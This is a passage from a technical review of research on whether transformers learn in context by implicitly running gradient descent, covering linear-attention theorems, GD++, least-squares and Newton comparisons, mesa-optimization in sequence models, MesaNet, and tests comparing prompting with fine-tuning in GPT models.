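$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,w_{\text{ridge}}^\top X^\top y\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2}$$

the usual formula for scaling one vector so that it lies as close as possible, on average, to another. (Here $\eta$ multiplies the sum over demonstrations, not the average.)

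Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, leave out the noise and let the inputs be correlated or differ in variance. The optimum is then one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the directions of the step. For independent inputs of equal variance this matrix reduces to a single learning rate. With $N$ demonstrations and $d$ standard Gaussian inputs, the rate is $N/(N+d+1)$ on the average loss, and a short calculation then gives the error that remains as a share of the variance of the answers:

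$$\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}$$

With 20 inputs and 40 demonstrations, the best single step has an error of 34%, while the deeper transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.06%. These figures don't show which algorithm the deeper model uses.

The loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck before it reaches the optimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training converges to the global optimum, assuming unlimited fresh prompts, infinitely small steps, and initial weights that satisfy a condition that keeps the layer's two weight matrices in balance. They leave other random starting points to future work. Experiments by von Oswald and colleagues suggest that ordinary training usually reaches the optimum too, although with some random seeds the loss barely moved for a long time before it suddenly dropped.

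Mahankali and colleagues also generated the answers with a random neural network instead of a linear rule, and the best single layer still took one gradient step on a linear regression loss. The proof requires some symmetry in how the answers depend on the inputs, but not linearity. This supports the suspicion about the architecture, since the layer fits a linear model even when the data do not come from one.

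All these theorems assume that the true weights average zero across tasks. *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. If the weights cluster around 5, a sensible learner starts from 5 and uses the demonstrations to correct it. Its initial guess for the query is five times the input, whatever the demonstrations are. The attention sum cannot supply this guess, because each of its terms contains a product of entries from a demonstration. The guess has to be in the query's answer entry from the beginning, which the construction of von Oswald and colleagues allows, but the standard set-up puts a zero there. Xie and colleagues show that the equivalence with one gradient step then no longer holds, and that extra heads cannot remove the resulting error.

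### More layers and GD++

A stack of $K$ layers can take $K$ gradient steps, as the table in the previous section illustrated. But the deeper models that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, even when its learning rate was tuned.

They explain the surplus by a part of the layer that the original construction leaves idle. Besides the labels, a layer can change the inputs too, at no extra cost, if the value matrix also passes on $x_i$ and $P$ multiplies it by a small negative number $-\gamma$:

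$$x_j \;\leftarrow\; x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

Gradient descent with this extra transformation is called GD++. The same matrix transforms every input, including the query, so a rule that is linear in the original inputs normally remains linear in the transformed ones. The transformation helps only later layers, which is why one-layer models show no sign of it.

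The transformation helps by making the curvature of the loss more even across directions. If the squared inputs along a direction add up to $\lambda$, the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in that direction before the transformation and $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ after it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81. Gradient descent must keep its learning rate low enough for the most sharply curved direction, which slows it down in the others. With the best fixed learning rate, the share of the error in the weights that remains after each step falls from two-thirds with the original curvatures to about a fifth with the new ones.

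The clearest evidence comes from a model that applied one layer twice with the same weights. Early in training it behaved like plain gradient descent, but later it matched GD++, both on ordinary tasks and on tasks outside the training range. The trained weights could again be averaged with hand-built ones without raising the loss. The learned $\gamma$ was 0.179 for prompts with 10 demonstrations, 0.099 for 25 and 0.029 for 100. It should shrink because the sum in the formula grows with the number of demonstrations.

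A model with five separate layers was harder to match. Von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all, before GD++ matched it almost perfectly. Simply averaging the weights now raised the loss, and GD++ matched the model less closely on inputs far outside the training range.

GD++ was introduced after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, and an algorithm with more adjustable parts will fit more models. This is a weak objection to the looped-model result, because GD++ needed only one additional number there and the weights themselves have the predicted form. It is a stronger objection to the five-layer result, which rests on behaviour alone. Even so, ten numbers are few compared with the hundreds of weights in the model, and a wrong algorithm with ten free numbers would not necessarily reproduce the model's answers on thousands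 of new tasks.

Ahn and colleagues found some independent theoretical support by analysing the training loss of multi-layer linear transformers, without fitting anything to a trained model. They identified critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, whose weights implement a generalised form of GD++. When the inputs are independent and equally spread, this is GD++ itself. A critical point need not be a minimum, and Mahankali and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that the slope can be made arbitrarily small, not that it reaches zero. But when Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer models, the weights had the structure described in the theorems, and the loss was close to zero.

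Von Oswald and colleagues also tried a non-linear problem, in which each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave with its own height and phase. They trained a multilayer perceptron followed by a linear attention layer, and compared it with a second model in which they fixed the attention layer to the hand-built gradient step and trained only the perceptron. The two models started from the same perceptron weights and learned nearly the same curves, before and after the attention layer's update. This is consistent with the trained model taking a gradient step on learned features, though only for a single step.

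### Complete transformers and least squares

Akyürek and colleagues trained a model much closer to a real language model, with softmax attention, perceptrons and 16 layers. It received inputs and answers as separate tokens, and each prompt contained 40 pairs with 8 inputs each. They compared the model with several textbook methods, including nearest neighbours, ridge regression, least squares, one step of gradient descent on all the demonstrations, and a single pass that takes one gradient step per demonstration.

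They measured how closely the model agreed with each textbook method in two ways. The first was the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the method's. For the second, they gave the model many extra queries and fitted a linear rule to its answers. This gave the weights that the model behaves as if it had, which they compared with the weights from each method.

The most informative prompts have fewer demonstrations than input dimensions, because many weight vectors then fit perfectly. If the only demonstration is (1, 1) → 2, the weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit. Least squares, in its usual form, picks the smallest weight vector that fits, here (1, 1). On data without noise, the 16-layer model agreed closely with least squares and much less well with the other methods.

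This result counts against a single step or a single pass of gradient descent, but not against longer runs. In the example, gradient descent from zero also reaches (1, 1) if it runs for long enough, because every step moves the weights along the demonstrated input. More generally, many small steps from zero lead to the same solution as least squares. The model could be taking many gradient steps, using GD++, or computing the formula directly.

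According to Akyürek and colleagues, the algorithm that best matches a transformer's predictions changes with depth, from gradient descent in shallow models to ridge regression and exact least squares in deeper ones. It also changes with the noise in the training data, and large models come close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. These results fit well with the one-layer theorems. Training moves a model towards the best statistical answer, and the model gets as close as its size allows, which with one linear layer means one gradient step.

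Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that try to predict a chosen quantity from the model's activations. In the late layers, the probes recovered the implicit model's weight vector and the moment matrices, which are sums of products of the data such as $X^\top y$. Recovering the weight vector is good evidence that the model represents a fitted rule and does not merely compare the query with stored examples. But the moment matrices don't help distinguish between algorithms, because $X^\top y$ occurs both in the least-squares formula and in the first step of gradient descent. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers call this part of their evidence preliminary.

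Even simple attention can implement a direct formula. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear self-attention that outputs the exact least-squares answer for rules with one input and an intercept. Like the gradient constructions, this shows only that suitable weights exist. But it means we can't infer that a model uses gradient descent just because it has linear attention.

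### Telling algorithms apart by their speed

We can distinguish algorithms that reach the same answer by the number of steps they need. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. The largest curvature limits $\eta$, so the error takes longest to shrink in the direction of smallest curvature. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, as *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) notes.

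Newton's method avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix $S = X^\top X / N$. A transformer has no operation for inverting a matrix, but it can approximate the inverse by repeated multiplication:

$$M \;\leftarrow\; 2M - M S M$$

If $M$ starts as $\eta I$, the share of the error left in each direction starts at $1-\eta\lambda$, and each round squares it. After $k$ rounds it is $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2^k}$, the same as after $2^k$ steps of gradient descent. For a flat direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, ten steps of gradient descent leave about 90% of the error, while ten rounds of Newton's method leave about 0.003%. The number of rounds Newton's method needs grows with the logarithm of $\kappa$ rather than with $\kappa$. Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can represent this procedure (cited in Mahankali and colleagues).

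Reading a prediction off every layer and tracking how it improves provides a test that final answers cannot. If the error in a flat direction shrinks by the same factor at each layer, the model is probably taking plain gradient steps, whereas if the error is squared at each layer, the model is behaving like Newton's method. A layer may also perform more than one round of the algorithm, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the total improvement.

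On this measure, GD++ is hardly a form of gradient descent. After $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, the remaining error is a polynomial of degree $K$ in the curvature $\lambda$. Each GD++ layer also triples the degree of the curvature in the next layer, so the total degree is $(3^K-1)/2$. For five layers, the degrees are 5 for gradient descent and 121 for GD++, compared with 32 for five rounds of Newton's method. A higher degree doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but it allows much faster progress in flat directions. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the transformation resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse matrix. The multi-layer experiments therefore support the claim that the model fits a linear rule in steps more strongly than the claim that these steps are ordinary gradient descent.

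The preconditioned steps of Ahn and colleagues also differ from Newton's method in that training fixes their matrix to suit the typical prompt, whereas Newton's method computes a new inverse for each prompt. GD++ lies in between, because its $\gamma$ is fixed but its transformation depends on the inputs in the prompt.

Heavy-ball gradient descent adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. This momentum takes little extra computation and reduces the number of steps from the order of the condition number $\kappa$ to the order of $\sqrt{\kappa}$. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports that a one-layer linear attention model learns this method when it can use a chain of thought, producing intermediate results and reading them back in. The model's task is to output the weight vector rather than a prediction for a query.

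### Softmax attention and classification

Most of the precise matches so far concern linear attention. When von Oswald and colleagues used softmax attention, a single head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, but adding a second head closed much of the gap. In the trained two-head layer, the unwanted parts of the two heads' matrices had opposite signs and cancelled almost exactly, as the two-head correction described earlier requires. The match was still weaker than with linear attention, and layer normalisation also weakened it.

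*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) suggests that long contexts reduce the problem. It considers a single softmax head that computes its keys and queries from the inputs and its values from the answers. Under certain conditions on the data, as the context grows, the direction of the head's output approaches that of one gradient step on the expected squared error. The length of the step still depends on the query, and the result applies to chosen weights, not trained ones.

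Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, take a different approach and ask what softmax attention does naturally. Their answer is a gradient step with a kernel, the similarity measure introduced in the previous section. If all inputs have length 1, the Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ is

$$e^{-\|x_i - x_q\|^2/2\sigma^2} \;=\; e^{-1/\sigma^2}\; e^{\,x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$$

The last factor is the exponential of a match score, the same quantity softmax computes before dividing by the total. One kernel gradient step from zero sums the demonstrated labels, weighted by these exponentials. Softmax attention computes the same sum and divides it by the total weight, which acts like a learning rate that falls when many demonstrations lie close to the query.

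The experiments used classification instead of regression. Each prompt had 100 labelled points from five classes, and the loss was cross-entropy, which penalises assigning a low probability to the correct class. Once the kernel width and a constant that scales the learning rate were tuned, one kernel step closely matched a trained softmax layer on individual prompts. A linear attention layer trained on the same task matched an ordinary gradient step. Some softmax layers instead learned to attend to the points furthest from the query and rule out those points' labels.

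The gradient description is less compelling here than for linear attention, for two reasons. The learning rate depends on the query, so no single updated model gives the predictions for all queries. Kernel smoothing also describes a single layer equally well, as with the kernel step in the previous section.

In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) find a case in which softmax attention matches a gradient method exactly, over any number of layers. The labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, and a separate token stores the current weights $\theta$. With $z_i = y_i x_i$ and the exponential loss $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$, which is small when all demonstrations are on the correct side of the boundary, the gradient divided by the loss satisfies

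$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} \;=\; \frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}$$

The right side is softmax attention with scores $-\theta^\top z_i$ and values $z_i$. Adding a multiple of it to $\theta$ is a step of normalised gradient descent. The division in softmax, which was a problem in linear regression, is part of the algorithm here.

Zhang and Cao also prove that training can produce such a layer, but they use an unusual target, the result of one plain gradient step from a random $\theta$. The layer therefore learns to imitate a gradient method instead of learning to answer queries. They stress that it learns normalised steps even though its targets come from plain ones, but the two differ little during training. With many demonstrations and a random start, the loss is about the same for every prompt, so dividing by it only changes the learning rate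 by a constant factor. The difference matters only when they apply the layer repeatedly and the loss falls, since plain steps would then shrink and normalised ones do not. Their proof does not show whether a softmax layer trained only to predict labels would learn the same procedure.

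## Does next-token training produce a learner inside the model?

Regression prompts largely force a model to learn from its context, because each one poses a new problem. A language model gets a stream of tokens with no marked demonstrations or queries, and its training objective penalises every prediction. How the loss adds up over a sequence determines whether this training also favours a model that learns as it reads.

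### The loss as the length of a code

Suppose a sender transmits a sequence $d_1, \dots, d_N$ to a receiver who has the same predictor. A symbol to which the predictor gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so expected symbols are cheap. In prequential coding, both sides refit the predictor after every symbol. A learning algorithm $T$ turns the first $t$ symbols into a model $W_t = T(d_1,\dots,d_t)$, which encodes the next one. The receiver has already decoded those symbols and can compute $W_t$ too, so the sender never has to transmit it. The whole message costs

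$$L(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{W_t}(d_{t+1})$$

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that this is also the training loss of a sequence model. A transformer with weights $\theta$ gives the next symbol a probability that depends on the symbols so far. If $W_t$ stands for its activations after $t$ symbols, and $T_\theta$ for the computation that produced them, the summed next-token loss equals $L(T_\theta)$ term by term, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the code.

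Coin tosses show why next-token training rewards learning within a sequence. Suppose each sequence has ten tosses of a coin with its own unknown bias. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of one half has a total log loss of 10 bits. Laplace's rule gives heads the probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), and its loss on a sequence with nine heads and one tail is 6.8 bits. A predictor given this coin's 90% probability of heads from the start would have a loss of 4.7 bits. The extra 2.1 bits come from having to learn the bias from the tosses, and a learner that needs fewer tosses to do so has a lower loss.

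Learning within the sequence helps only if the coins have different biases. On five heads and five tails, Laplace's rule has a total loss of 11.4 bits, which is higher than the loss of the predictor that never learns. If every coin were fair, learning within the sequence would only add to the loss, and it would be better to store the bias in the weights.

Elmoznino and colleagues also argue that next-token training pushes the implicit model to be simple as well as accurate. The shortest description of a large data set consists of a description of its source plus the bits needed to encode the data once the source is known, so a short code requires both. But the code length leaves out the description of $T_\theta$ itself, which in a language model has billions of weights. Training on many tasks prevents $T_\theta$ from memorising a single data set, but a complicated rule can still take few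 bits to encode if it was common in training.

One test of the argument compared two transformers that differed only in the queries they were trained on. The first learned to predict labels for new inputs, as usual, and the second learned to predict labels for inputs already in its context. Both had to compress the context into a short vector first, so that the second could not just look up the answer. The two predicted new points equally well when contexts were long, but the second did worse when they were short, and on noisy curves it fitted high-degree polynomials to the noise. The difference was small for linear regression and larger for harder tasks.

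None of this determines which algorithm $T_\theta$ is. Elmoznino and colleagues obtain the equality by naming two parts of one computation, which can be done for any sequence predictor, including one that compares the current symbol with stored examples. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two procedures that produce the same probabilities have the same loss. The argument also doesn't guarantee that training gets close to the minimum. On a code-breaking task based on the game Mastermind, an ordinary network trained by gradient descent overtook the bottlenecked transformer once it had enough data, and GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that only counted how often each label had occurred.

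Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, 2025) reach a similar conclusion from information theory and claim that it holds for any architecture. They argue that a well-trained predictor has to adapt to its context, especially when the data come from a non-ergodic source, in which a single sequence, however long, does not reveal the statistics of the whole. The collection of different coins is an example. They also predict how the loss falls along the context, which is again a claim about the model's predictions.

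### Learning the rule of a linear system

To find out what algorithm training produces, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, replaced the regression prompts of the earlier work with sequences that follow a rule:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + \text{noise}$$

Each $s_t$ is a vector, usually with ten entries, and $A$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Every sequence has a new $A$. The transformer has to predict each vector from the ones before it, and no training prompt contains labelled examples. If it learns $A$ from the sequence, the natural inner objective at time $t$ is

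$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\| s_{i+1} - W s_i \|^2$$

Each vector is the label for the one before it and the input for the one after, so an early layer would again have to copy neighbours into one token. The first layer does this in seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and perceptrons. It attends almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the data, and a linear probe can recover the previous vector from its output almost perfectly. When the model saw only 5 coordinates of a 15-dimensional state, one observation was not enough to predict the next, and the first layer stored several past observations, as the theory requires.

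When its input tokens already held both vectors, a single layer of linear attention again learned to perform one gradient step, as shown by both its weights and its predictions. The match became essentially perfect once the comparison algorithm could also use its own starting weights.

Deeper models needed a new construction. A token can only see what comes before it, so if the layers simply repeated the gradient step, each token would correct its label with a different implicit model, fitted to its own past. The alternative is to leave the labels alone and transform the current input. Let $M = \sum_i s_i s_i^\top + \lambda^{-1} I$, where the sum runs over the inputs so far. The ridge regression prediction is then

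$$\Big(\sum_i s_{i+1} s_i^\top\Big)\, M^{-1} s_t$$

One gradient step from zero produces the expression in brackets. If earlier layers can replace $s_t$ with $M^{-1}s_t$, one final step gives the exact ridge answer. These layers can approach $M^{-1}s_t$ by repeating $z \leftarrow z + \alpha (s_t - M z)$ until $z$ stops changing, which happens when $Mz = s_t$. Linear attention can compute $Mz$, so each layer can perform one iteration. Von Oswald and colleagues use a faster variant.

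They looked for this algorithm in six-layer linear models. The weights were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss in performance, but the resulting formula was too convoluted to match to the construction. They therefore trained probes on the activations, which recovered both the next vector and $M^{-1}s_t$ more accurately with each layer. Complete transformers with softmax showed the same pattern. A model with $k$ attention layers also had about the same error as $k$ steps of the constructed algorithm, even though the algorithm had been tuned for its own best performance and not to resemble the model.

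The first probe is weak evidence, because any network that refines its prediction layer by layer would pass it. The probe for $M^{-1}s_t$ is stronger evidence, because it tests for a more specific quantity and a control supports it. When every sequence followed the same $A$, as in the case of the identical coins, the models beat the gradient algorithm easily, the probe for $M^{-1}s_t$ barely improved with depth, and the weights lost their clear structure. Still, nobody altered $M^{-1}s_t$ inside the network to see whether the prediction changed accordingly.

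Another explanation is that the model finds similar vectors earlier in the sequence and copies what came after them, as circuits called induction heads do. To copy the best match, the model needs the softmax to select sharply among earlier vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough entries, the loss hardly changed unless they replaced the first layer, which copies vectors between positions. This is evidence that the model makes a linear fit rather than copying the best match.

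I think the most persuasive test would be whether the model makes a mistake that only the proposed algorithm makes, and one of the experiments comes close to this test.

After training on these sequences alone, the models received ordinary regression prompts in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ Their error rose briefly, then fell as more pairs arrived. The copying layer joins every token to its predecessor, so it also treats each new input $x_{i+1}$ as the label of the unrelated $y_i$. Least squares fitted to the same overlapping pairs shows the same initial rise in error. Adding a specially tuned separator token between the pairs improved the results considerably.

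Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves ridge regression exactly at every position, with the keys as inputs and the values as labels. A single mesa-layer beat the six-layer linear model on the synthetic sequences. They then trained small language models with two or four attention layers on the Pile, a large collection of English text, keeping softmax attention in the first layer. Models that used mesa-layers in the remaining layers always beat those that used linear attention. The mesa-layer models matched all-softmax models at two layers and came close at four. Von Oswald and colleagues say these results hint that standard transformers might optimise internally, but cannot establish whether they do.

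### When training converges to a gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked when training provably leads to the one-step algorithm. They studied a single linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences $s_{t+1} = A s_t$, with tokens that already hold two consecutive vectors. The matrix $A$ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed and keeps its magnitude. Only $A$ and the first vector, $s_1$, are random.

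The condition requires that certain fourth and sixth moments of $s_1$ are finite. It also requires that any product of powers of up to four different coordinates of $s_1$ averages to zero if one of the coordinates appears only to the first power. Independent coordinates with the same distribution and mean zero, such as Gaussian ones, satisfy this. Under this condition, the off-diagonal weights do not change during training. If the weights also start out diagonal, training with infinitely small steps converges to a model that performs one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss $L_t$, even though the training loss is not convex.

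The resulting algorithm can still predict badly. After one step with rate $\eta/(t-1)$, the implicit model is

$$W = A\,\Big(\frac{\eta}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_i s_i^*\Big)$$

where the star marks the conjugate transpose. The prediction is right only if the bracket leaves $s_t$ unchanged. In a long sequence the rotations average out the off-diagonal entries, and the bracket multiplies coordinate $j$ by $\eta\, s_{1j}^2$. Training on long sequences sets $\eta$ to the fourth moment of a coordinate divided by its sixth, which for a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ is $3\sigma^4/15\sigma^6 = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. On average, then, the layer predicts one-fifth of the true value, however long the context.

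The rate is so low because large coordinates dominate the squared error. A coordinate of size $\sqrt5\,\sigma$ comes out exactly right, while smaller ones come out too small and larger ones too large. A layer with one fixed rate can recover the rule only if the data meet a stronger condition, which in effect requires all non-zero coordinates to have the same magnitude. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a first vector whose only non-zero entry is $c$ or $-c$. They prove that their moment condition is both necessary and sufficient under the earlier assumptions, and note that common distributions such as the Gaussian fail it.

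They also show that the first condition matters. If every sequence starts from the vector of all ones, the off-diagonal weights receive a gradient, and training does not end at a plain gradient step on $L_t$. This counterexample refutes the general claim but leaves open what happens for other distributions. In simulations the weights became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which resembles preconditioned gradient descent. The theorem supports the idea that next-token training can produce an optimiser, but plain gradient descent depends on a symmetry in the data that we have no reason to expect in text.

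### Richer sequences

*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) bounds the error that deep linear transformers can achieve on noisy linear dynamical systems. The result shows what suitably constructed weights can do, and does not establish which algorithm training selects.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on a more demanding mixture. Each context interleaves pieces of sequences from several linear systems, with a symbol labelling each piece. When a label returns, the model should resume the matching sequence where it stopped. The trained models did this with at least two mechanisms: one used the label to recall how the resumed sequence should start, and the other largely ignored the labels and predicted from the previous token and the context. The models learned to continue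 a resumed sequence much earlier in training than they learned to restart it. Even in this toy problem, a single inner fit does not explain everything the model learned to do with its context.

### Layers that optimise by design

Other researchers have built the inner fit into the architecture. *Test-time regression* (2025) describes many existing sequence layers as fitting a map from keys to values and then applying it to the query vector. Linear attention, for instance, takes one gradient step per token on the loss $-v_t^\top W k_t$, which is lower when the output $W k_t$ points towards the value $v_t$. DeltaNet, a related layer, takes one step per token on the squared error $\tfrac12\|v_t - W k_t\|^2$.

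von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, go further and minimise the squared error over all tokens so far. Their layer keeps two running sums, $G_t$ of the products $v_i k_i^\top$ and $H_t$ of the products $k_i k_i^\top$, with factors that let old tokens fade. Its output is

$$G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

where $\Lambda$ is a ridge penalty. A standard numerical solver, the conjugate gradient method, handles the inverse. The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time in training, whereas this version works in parallel, which allowed models with up to a billion weights.

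At that size, after training on 50 billion tokens, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models, which carry a memory of fixed size, and about as well on average as a transformer. MesaNet did better early in a sequence and the transformer later. On tests of recalling facts from the context, MesaNet scored 42% and the transformer 52%. With a hundred demonstrations of word unscrambling, MesaNet scored 10% and the transformer 7%, but the transformer did better on translation from demonstrations.

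*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) also builds in ridge regression, in models of up to 3 billion weights.

An untrained MesaNet already solves a least-squares problem at every token, though with random keys and values, because engineers wrote the solver into the layer. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) says such layers learn their map in context "by the very structure of the recurrence". Good results from them are therefore not evidence that ordinary attention does the same, since the claim about transformers concerns what training does to a general-purpose layer.

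The 2023 work proposed the mesa-layer, which solves least squares in a single layer, partly to test whether standard transformers approximate that solution over many layers. The mesa-layer should help if they do, but it could help just as much if they don't, by supplying an ability they lack. Similar average losses don't answer the question either, as the differences between MesaNet and the transformer show.

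Even when a layer is built to update a small internal model by gradient descent as it reads, the inner loss can be a poor guide to what the updates contribute. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports experiments on such layers. The researchers reversed the sign of every inner gradient, so that each update increased the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. Performance stayed about the same and sometimes improved slightly. With linear attention, this can happen because reversing the updates reverses the sign of the output, and training can reverse it back through the matrix $P$.

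MesaNet's solver seems to help. With zero solver steps, the layer becomes gated linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues trained separately as a baseline. With a billion weights, this baseline scored 40% on recall and 7% on unscrambling, against MesaNet's 42% and 10%. Training still determines what MesaNet fits, because it sets the matrices that produce the keys and values. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, training produces MesaNet's inner objectives but its optimiser is built in, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn both.

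## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

The hypothesis has two versions. In the version from the regression experiments, the forward pass fits a small implicit model, such as a linear map, to the demonstrations. Dai and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version for GPT, in which reading the demonstrations has the effect of fine-tuning the language model itself. Most tests address this second version, because anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it and compare the results. The first is harder to test because nobody knows where in a language model to look for a small implicit model, or what its inputs and labels would be.

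### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks, such as grading film reviews or sorting news articles by topic. Each model answered the test questions under three conditions: with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on those same demonstrations, with none in the prompt.

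Dai and colleagues used an unusual form of fine-tuning. They changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, took one gradient step per demonstration in prompt order, and used the same text template as the prompt. They chose these restrictions to make the comparison fair, but then reported some of them as findings. They list four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share. Three of these were built into the setup, namely the same examples, the same order and an effect confined to keys and values. The fourth is that both perform gradient descent, which is the claim they set out to support. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* calls the list "tautologies, not novel results".

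The measured similarities are better evidence. Dai and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong zero-shot but right after fine-tuning, and counted how many it also got right with demonstrations in the prompt. The average was 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But prompting gets most questions right anyway. On SST2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% zero-shot, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least 75% of all the zero-shot errors, so it would also correct most of the errors that fine-tuning corrected even if the two methods were unrelated.

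These accuracies also count against the hypothesis, since the demonstrations added 22 percentage points when used in the prompt but only 3 when used as training data. On SST5, which has five grades of sentiment, Dai and colleagues first tried 36 learning rates for the smaller model, and none improved on its zero-shot score. A finer search found one that raised the score from 39.3% to 39.5%, while prompting reached 45%.

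They also compared activations. At each layer they took the attention output for the last token, subtracted its zero-shot value, and computed the cosine similarity between the change due to the prompt and the change due to fine-tuning. The similarity averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger. Random changes scored about zero, as expected in a space with this many dimensions, so the similarity isn't due to chance. But a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which is a weak similarity for two procedures that are supposed to be the same.

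The attention weights gave a similar result. In the small model, their pattern over the query's own tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the original model's pattern and 0.44 with the fine-tuned model's. In the larger model the figures were 0.36 and 0.43, though fine-tuning did not change the similarity on SST2.

According to the forum post, random changes are too easy a baseline because they usually make a model worse, whereas prompting and fine-tuning both make it better.

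For further evidence, Dai and colleagues tested momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent that might also improve attention if attention values act as gradients. They trained two models with 350 million weights each, and in one they added a running average of past values to each attention output. The addition raised average accuracy on six tasks with demonstrations from 51.9% to 54.7%. But a running average also gives recent tokens more weight, and they note that other researchers had already found this useful in language modelling. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the values being gradients.

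### Random updates and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated these measurements on the smaller model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found a problem with the main measurement. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot value, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the zero-shot output. Suppose that the prompt adds a random vector $r$ to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In many dimensions the three vectors are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the change due to the prompt is

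$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r - z}{2\|z\|}$$

and the change due to fine-tuning is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both changes now contain $-z$, so they point partly in the same direction:

$$\frac{(r-z)^\top (r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{4\|z\|^2} = \frac14$$

Two unrelated changes thus score 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Smaller changes score lower. The score is 0.15 if $r$ and $r'$ are only as long as $z$, and almost zero if they are very small. In the real model, removing the scaling cut the average score over the six tasks by nearly half, from 0.19 to 0.10.

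The comparison of attention weights had a different fault, which was that it used the weights themselves rather than their changes from the zero-shot pattern. Two patterns could therefore score well simply because neither had changed much. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead and got an average score of 0.27.

They then ran the whole comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from its prompt. Any similarity it shows therefore cannot come from a learning procedure acquired in training. The table gives their scores for three of the tasks. MR contains film reviews with two labels, and the task in CB is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

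| Cosine similarity between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning | SST5 | MR | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained model | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained model | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Over the five tasks with this comparison, the attention outputs average 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. This measure therefore seems to reflect the architecture or the comparison method, not anything the model learned in training. The attention weights support the hypothesis slightly more, averaging 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, but most of that gap comes from SST5.

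### Gradients depend on later layers

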